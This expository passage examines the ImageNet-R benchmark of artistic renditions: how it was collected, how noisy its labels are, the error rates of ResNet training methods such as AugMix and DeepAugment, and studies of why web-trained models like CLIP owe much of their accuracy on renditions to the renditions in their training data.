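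The dataset also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, kept only black-and-white results and deleted unsuitable pictures by hand. They wanted 50 drawings per class and added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the mirrored copies, some completely black pictures, and the drawings for "pirate ship", which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

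ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because some objects rarely appear in art. Renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than renditions of radiators. Workers would also have struggled to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, so leaving out such classes reduced the number of wrong labels. Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted classes so different that confusing two of them would be an obvious mistake. They did not fully achieve this, since 31 of the 200 classes are dog breeds, and toy poodles and standard poodles are separate classes.

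The workers only had to confirm that a picture showed, say, a lighthouse, which is easier than naming the object without a hint. Their approval shows that people can recognise the object once they know what to look for, but it doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with the networks'.

### How clean the shift and the labels are

ImageNet's annotators were told to reject paintings and drawings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has to recognise renditions almost entirely from what it learned from photographs. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand and used them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They estimate that about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 15,000, are renditions, and that the share is at least 0.4%.

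They also labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R by hand. They counted 859 as renditions, 22 as natural images and 119 as ambiguous, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand. The shift from photographs to renditions is therefore nearly complete. The exceptions probably make the test slightly easier, because the training set contains a few renditions and the test set contains a few images close to ordinary photographs.

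Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of wrong labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They had already relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, far more than the organisers' own check had suggested. For ImageNet-R, they took the 22,622 pictures on which two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. This shared answer differed from the picture's label in 4.99% of cases. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong in 2.97% of cases according to the corrected labels. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference gives the number of mislabelled renditions:

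(4.99% − 2.97%) × 22,622 ≈ 456

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, since the pictures on which the models disagreed may contain more wrong labels. But both models were 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate on the renditions within ImageNet itself, so some of the 456 may be the models' mistakes. The 456 pictures make up 1.5% of ImageNet-R, the smallest share among the six test sets examined, compared with 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch. So few wrong labels explain very little of a 63.9% error rate.

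Selecting pictures that networks had already misclassified would have been a bigger problem, because many of those pictures may be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers it tested got wrong, and found that 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. Hendrycks and colleagues did not select renditions by whether networks failed on them, so ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-R are better evidence of how often it fails than the low scores on ImageNet-D.

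### The first results

The table shows the 2020 error rates in percent. The photographs are ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, and the gap is the difference between the two error rates.

| Network | Renditions | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 63.2 | 7.0 | 56.2 |
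| ResNet-50 with ten times as many labelled images | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |

Adding labelled images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. Training on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered a larger network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many renditions, so the network may have already seen some during training.

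Self-attention modules, which help a CNN relate distant parts of a picture, lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions by 0.7 points. Another kind of attention module slightly raised the error of three larger networks. Increasing the network's size helped more than self-attention did. ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, had an error 5.2 points lower with the same training images.

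Altering the training images with style transfer, AugMix or DeepAugment raised accuracy by about five or six points. Adding speckle noise, which randomly brightens or darkens each pixel, raised it by less than two.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, blends several mildly altered copies of a photograph:

1. It makes three copies and applies between one and three simple operations to each, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels.
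2. It blends the three copies, giving each a random weight.
3. It blends the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending several short chains gives a wide variety of pictures that still look much like the original.

AugMix makes two such versions of each photograph and trains the network to give similar answers to all three pictures. The quantity to minimise is:

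loss = classification error on the original + λ × disagreement

Here λ sets how much the disagreement counts. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the three pictures, and *M* is their average, then:

disagreement = ⅓ × [KL(*p*₁, *M*) + KL(*p*₂, *M*) + KL(*p*₃, *M*)]

KL(*p*, *M*) measures how far *p* is from the average, *M*. It is the sum, over all classes, of *p* × log(*p*/*M*). Suppose a network that distinguishes only cats and dogs gives "cat" 90% on the original, 90% on the first version and 30% on the second. The average is 70%, and the disagreement is 0.19 with natural logarithms. The disagreement would be zero if the network gave "cat" 90% on all three.

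DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through neural networks whose calculations it randomly alters, for example by setting some of the weights to zero or reversing their signs. Hendrycks and colleagues used two networks, one designed to compress pictures and the other to enlarge them. Normally, either would return a picture much like the one it received. The altered networks return pictures with strange colours and textures that still show the object. The classifier then trains on the original photographs together with a distorted copy from each network.

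The distorting network does not need to be trained. When Hendrycks and colleagues used networks with random designs and random weights, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, about the same as the 57.8% with the two trained networks. Combining the random networks with the two trained ones lowered the error to 56.0%. The variety of distortions therefore seems to matter more than their resemblance to any artistic style.

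Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave the lowest ResNet-50 error rate on ImageNet-R, 53.2%, which was 10.7 points lower than with ordinary training.

### A smaller gap with more errors

The gap alone is a poor measure of robustness because it can shrink even when a network gets worse at both photographs and renditions. Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points, the smallest gap in the table, but raised its error on renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%. The gap shrank only because the error on photographs rose more, from 7.9% to 25.1%.

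Ranking methods by the gap between the two error rates would put adversarial training ahead of DeepAugment with AugMix, although its error rate on renditions was 15 percentage points higher. A network that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. The ratio of the two accuracies can also mislead. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on renditions was 42% of its accuracy on photographs, compared with 39% for the ordinary network, even though the ordinary network recognised more renditions. A fair comparison therefore needs both error rates.

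### What changes when a photograph becomes a rendition

Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, wrote in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that ImageNet-R "emphasizes shape over texture". This is true in that most renditions lack the object's natural texture. In the hand-labelled sample of 1,000 pictures, Mayilvahanan and colleagues generally counted a picture as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and 859 met that standard. But renditions usually change other cues too. The table lists typical changes for some media, though individual works vary.

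| Rendition | Surface | Outline and proportions | Colour | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing | blank or hatched | mostly kept | removed | usually blank |
| Realistic painting | brushstrokes, often with visible fur or feathers | mostly kept | mostly kept | often kept |
| Cartoon | flat | exaggerated | simplified | simplified or blank |
| Bronze sculpture | metal | mostly kept | that of the metal | a park or museum |
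| Plush toy | fabric | rounder, with a larger head | often kept | a room |
| Origami | folded paper | angular and simplified | that of the paper | a table |

Researchers can't attribute an ImageNet-R error to texture, because each rendition is a separate work rather than a copy of a photograph with only the texture changed. If ResNet-50 fails to recognise an origami fox, it may have relied on the fur, the rounded muzzle, the red colour or the snowy background of a photograph. The medium can also add a misleading cue, as when VGG-19 ranked "envelope" among its top answers for outline drawings of other objects.

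The average error is also hard to interpret because Hendrycks and colleagues give a single rate for all media. Even a breakdown by medium would not separate the media cleanly, because the 15 labels listed in *Vision-Flan* (2024) include both "art" and "painting", as well as "deviantart" and "misc".

*Composed Image Retrieval for Training-Free Domain Conversion* (2024) gives some evidence that some media are harder than others. It used part of ImageNet-R to test how well methods find pictures of the same object in another medium. The paper's own method scored 11.8 with origami and 36 to 37 with cartoons, sculptures and toys. These are retrieval scores, so they do not translate into classification errors, but they fit the idea that renditions are harder when they change the object's shape as well as its surface.

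Networks also learn different things from different media. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) reports that training on photographs together with sparse line sketches could make networks less robust, while training on photographs together with sketches that had realistic shading and detail made them more robust. A line sketch removes texture, but also the shading that helps convey three-dimensional form.

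### Do the results support the texture hypothesis?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that standard networks fail on renditions, which have different textures, and that distorting the textures of the training images recovers some of the accuracy. They also tested the same methods on photographs of shopfronts. A ResNet-50 trained on shopfronts in North America misclassified 27.2% of new ones from the same region but 56.7% of those in France. AugMix lowered the error rate in France only to 55.4%, and style transfer and DeepAugment raised it to about 59%. The methods that help with renditions therefore do not help with unfamiliar pictures in general. This fits the texture hypothesis, but French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which none of these distortions imitates.

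The results for AugMix are a problem for the argument. According to Hendrycks and colleagues in the 2019 paper, AugMix preserves much of a picture's local statistics, which are roughly what researchers mean by texture. Yet it lowered the error on renditions almost as much as style transfer, which replaces the texture. AugMix rotates and shifts pictures and trains the classifier to give consistent answers, so it may also help with changes in outline and position.

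The reason larger networks do better is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that size reduces texture bias, but they did not measure that bias. Geirhos and colleagues had found that ResNet-152 was still biased towards texture. Larger networks may instead be better at recognising objects from whichever cues remain.

The limited benefit of style transfer isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis either. The network trained with style transfer matches the ImageNet accuracy and corruption score of the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both photographs and stylized images. Gavrikov and Keuper found that this ResNet-50 still mostly preferred texture, while the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix slightly preferred shape. The latter also made fewer errors on renditions. Adversarial training doesn't fit this pattern, because it generally raises shape bias but increased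 the errors here. A preference for shape is evidently not enough if the network also becomes worse at recognising objects.

Results on ImageNet-Sketch provide some evidence that texture plays a role. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) applies randomly chosen filters to training images, which changes the local texture but mostly preserves larger shapes. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches from 10.3% to 18.1%, about the same as the 17.6% from training on Stylized-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tried to discourage reliance on local patterns more directly. They attached small classifiers to an early layer of AlexNet, each predicting the object from one small area, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. Accuracy on the sketches rose only from 12.0% to 13.1%, but the retrained network did recognise an Afghan hound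 that the ordinary AlexNet had labelled a mop, presumably because of its fur.

*Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation via Dynamic Sample Selection* (2023) compares methods that adapt ResNet-50 to the test pictures. ResNet-50 normally rescales its filter responses with averages stored during training. A method called BN Adapt uses averages from the test pictures instead, which lowered the error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 60.3%. Style transfer also works by changing the averages and spread of filter responses, so part of ResNet-50's difficulty probably comes from the unfamiliar overall look of renditions. But most of the errors remained, and the best method in the comparison, which also keeps training the network on the unlabelled test pictures, still misclassified 56.0%.

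## Why models trained on web images do well on ImageNet-R

The best CLIP model of 2021 recognised 88.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, more than twice as many as a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Much of this advantage comes from the training data, because images collected from the web include millions of drawings, toys and other renditions. Removing the training images most similar to the test pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy by only about three points, so CLIP has not simply memorised those pictures. But when researchers removed nearly all renditions from the training data, CLIP's average accuracy on rendition tests fell by almost half.

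### From CLIP to the models of 2026

All figures are accuracies in percent. The one for the best CLIP model comes from Radford and colleagues, and the others come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.2 | 39.8 |
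| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's 400 million web images | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M, a public collection of web images | 62.9 | 73.5 |
| Best CLIP model of 2021 | OpenAI's 400 million web images | 76.2 | 88.9 |

ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, so CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R does not mean that it recognises renditions more accurately than photographs. In 2020, ResNet-50 was 56.0 percentage points less accurate on renditions than on photographs of the same 200 classes. Even if the best CLIP model recognised every photograph of those classes, it would be only 11.1 points less accurate on the renditions.

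The smaller CLIP models are a clearer sign that something other than general accuracy is involved. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 is 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but 29 points more accurate on renditions.

The vision transformer architecture does not explain the difference. *DINOv2* (2023) compares several transformers by keeping their filters fixed and training a simple classifier on top with ImageNet photographs. A large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a bigger collection of web images, scored 87.8% on ImageNet-R. Two transformers trained on ImageNet's images without labels scored 34.4% and 37.0%, slightly less than ResNet-101.

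A model can also score high without training on captions. The model in *DINOv3* (2025) was trained on images alone and did about as well on ImageNet-R as leading models trained with captions. One of those is the model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which averaged 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness tests. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes another, SigLIP2, whose training combines captions with learning from images alone and careful data selection. In September 2026, *IronViT* (2026) compared these two with newer models on ImageNet and four variants, including ImageNet-R. The two still had the highest average accuracy among models that classified the pictures without further training.

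### Is it the captions or the images?

Radford and colleagues suspected from the start that CLIP did well on ImageNet-R because its training data contained a lot of creative content. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, acknowledges that it generalises poorly to images its training data do not cover. CLIP recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 99.75% for people. Similarly, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP is more robust than standard models on natural distribution shifts such as ImageNet-R, but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

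However, CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, any of which might have helped. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, the kinds of image, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective of matching images with their captions.

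They needed a measure that would not reward a network merely for being more accurate in general. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better on renditions, so Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship and measured how far a new network lies above it:

effective robustness = accuracy on renditions − accuracy expected from ImageNet accuracy

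Suppose that ImageNet-trained networks with 60% accuracy on ImageNet typically recognise 25% of renditions, and those with 75% accuracy typically recognise 38%. A new network that scores 60% on ImageNet and 65% on renditions has an effective robustness of 40 points, because it scores 40 points above the typical 25%. A network that scores 75% on ImageNet and 38% on renditions has an effective robustness of zero, even though it recognises more renditions than a typical network with 60% accuracy.

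Earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images being the cause. To test whether captions were the cause, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images with CLIP's method and another with the ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the CLIP-style model with OpenAI's text encoder, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

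These models were weak. The best version trained with captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, so the experiment alone can't rule out that captions help a better model. Fang and colleagues also used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images that makes CLIP more robust when it is trained on them. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone, with SimCLR, and then trained it to classify about 1.7 million of them, labelling each by searching its caption for the name of an ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shifts. CLIP, trained on the same images with their full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

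In more than a hundred trials, changing the prompts did not produce real gains in effective robustness. Neither did training on ImageNet with other methods that match pairs. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kinds of images in the training data matter most, and that captions help mainly by making a varied training set easy to assemble. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the first conclusion, finding that CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet images typically lost more than half of their accuracy under distribution shifts, as ordinary classifiers did.

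The conclusion doesn't establish why web images help. They might help because they include renditions, or because their photographs are more varied than ImageNet's.

### Removing the images most like the test

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contain images very similar to the test images. They started with LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with most duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. They measured how similar two images were by comparing an existing CLIP model's outputs for them, which reflect both content and style.

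For each picture in ImageNet-R, the researchers found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. For example, if a test picture showed a plush panda and its closest match in ImageNet were a photograph of a panda with a similarity of 0.70, a LAION picture of another plush panda at 0.85 would be removed. A plush rabbit at 0.60 would stay unless it was too similar to some other test picture. After this step, no LAION image was more similar to a test picture than that picture's closest match in ImageNet.

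Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data.

| Removed because of similarity to | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Six ImageNet test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

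Removing the images closest to ImageNet-R from the training data lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, about a tenth of CLIP's 33-point lead over ResNet-101. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained without the closest images still scored 44.8%, compared with the about 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network with similar ImageNet accuracy.

Exact copies of test pictures could not have contributed much, because only 297 of the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M. But similarity to the training data matters for individual pictures. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

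Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and variety of its data. But they noted that many renditions of other objects remained in the training data. A model trained without sketches similar to the test's sketches of dogs could still learn what sketches look like from sketches of cats and chairs. They did not try to remove every rendition because that would have required a reliable way to recognise renditions.

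### Training on photographs alone

In the 2024 study *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built classifiers to estimate how many renditions ImageNet and LAION-200M contain. They estimate that between 7.9% and 13.9% of LAION-200M, or roughly 16 to 28 million images, are renditions, compared with about 15,000 images in ImageNet.

They set the classifiers to accept only images classified with high confidence, so that about 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correctly classified. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. Most of the remaining images were too ambiguous for either set.

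They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 |
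| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 |

The model trained only on photographs was almost as accurate on photographs as the one trained on the random sample, so the filtering had not made it worse in general. On renditions, it was little more than half as accurate as the other model. The gap grew slightly after Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed photographs and ambiguous pictures from the rendition tests, with the photograph-only model averaging 17.8% and the other 39.6%.

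They also trained the same model on smaller datasets, with between 4 and 45 million images. At every size, a model trained on photographs had only about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample on most of the cleaned rendition tests. More photographs did not make up for the missing renditions, at least in this range. The models of 2025 and 2026 learn from far larger collections. Billions of photographs might have a different effect, though nothing in these results suggests it.

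Models trained only on renditions had much higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R than those trained only on photographs. A small number of renditions also raised accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did. But some of what a model learns from photographs carries over to renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests.

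Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so LAION-Rendition may contain more pictures of the tested classes than the photographs it replaced. But such an imbalance is unlikely to explain why the added renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions while leaving accuracy on photographs unchanged.

### Why the two results are compatible

Mayilvahanan and colleagues present their 2024 finding as a direct challenge to the 2023 study. The measurements do not conflict, because the 2023 study removed pictures that resembled particular test pictures in both content and style, while the 2024 study removed renditions regardless of what they showed.

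Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the data from 2023 and found that most renditions were still there. After the removal of 12.4 million images similar to six test sets, renditions made up between 6.4% and 11.8% of the remaining images. That is about 12 to 22 million renditions, or roughly three quarters to four fifths of the original number. A model trained on them could still learn to recognize cartoons, sketches and toys well.

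The 2023 result therefore rules out close copies as the main reason for CLIP's success, and the 2024 result suggests that exposure to renditions in general is a large part of it. The 2024 study also shows that the first experiment did not prove that CLIP can generalise to kinds of image it has never seen.

### Sketches of dogs from sketches of cats

If CLIP needs renditions in its training data but not close copies of the test images, it may be combining what it has learned about an object with what it has learned about a style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

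They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder mainly on the captioned ImageNet photographs from Fang and colleagues. They added pictures from DomainNet, which shows each of its classes in several styles, including clipart, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same sketches.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
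|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, sketches of unrelated objects and sketches of the tested classes raised accuracy by 24.8 points. Training on other styles without any sketches produced 43% of that gain, and adding sketches of unrelated objects brought it to 70%. So CLIP can recognise a familiar object in a style it has seen only in images of other objects, or even in an unfamiliar style, but it does better when it has seen that kind of object in that style.

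Sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help, probably because the model learned a shortcut. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, and a model that has seen sketches of cats but never of dogs may learn that a sketch means "cat" and then mislabel sketches of dogs. When Kempf and colleagues used sketches of classes that were not possible answers, the shortcut could cause fewer errors, and accuracy rose.

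In one experiment, CLIP recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Changing the captions so they no longer named the style did not help. CLIP's intermediate layers processed doodles differently from other pictures, which may have prevented the model from applying what it had learned about the same objects from them.

Ordinary classifiers also improved when Kempf and colleagues added more styles, but CLIP stayed ahead. The researchers suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's lead. If so, language matters somewhat more than Fang and colleagues found.

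Kempf and colleagues think combining known objects with known styles could explain most of the accuracy that remained in the 2023 study. This is plausible, since that study's training data still contained millions of renditions. But they used small models and did not test them on ImageNet-R, so the share of CLIP's 88.9% accuracy that comes from such combinations is unknown.

### What an ImageNet-R score means after training on renditions

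ImageNet-R measures how well a network trained only on ImageNet can apply what it learned from photographs to renditions. A model trained on web images has already seen many renditions, so its score measures how well it recognises a familiar kind of image. That score is still useful to anyone who needs to classify cartoons or product drawings, but a high one is not evidence that the model can cope with an unfamiliar kind of image. It is also weak evidence that the model has stopped relying on texture, because a model can learn the flat colours of cartoons and the fabric of plush toys as additional textures.

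What a high score would show depends on what researchers remove from the training data:

| Removed from the training data | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| Close matches to the test pictures | The model does not depend on near-copies |
| All renditions of the 200 test classes | The model can combine known objects with known styles |
| All renditions | The model can recognise renditions after learning only from photographs |

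For models trained on web images, ImageNet-R tests generalization to unseen kinds of images, as intended, only if all renditions are removed from the training data. Researchers should also train the same model on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did in 2024, and check that both versions do equally well on photographs. Otherwise, a lower score on renditions might only reflect a smaller or poorer training set.

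The control must cover every part of the model's training, including any other model it learned from. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) used only ImageNet's images to train vision transformers to imitate DINOv2, which had learned from 142 million images. The largest of these students scored 73.9% on ImageNet-R, close to the 74.6% scored by a DINOv2 model of the same size. The student may have inherited what DINOv2 had learned from renditions, so its score doesn't show that a model can generalise this well from ImageNet's photographs alone.

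No filter removes every rendition. If 2% of LAION-Natural were renditions, that would be more than a million pictures, but the proportion would still be close to the 1.2% in ImageNet. LAION-Natural is therefore about as strict a control as ImageNet itself, with more than forty times as many images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released it, so researchers can use it to test new architectures and training methods. They can't use it to measure how much renditions contributed to the performance of a finished model such as Perception Encoder, because that would require retraining the model without them.
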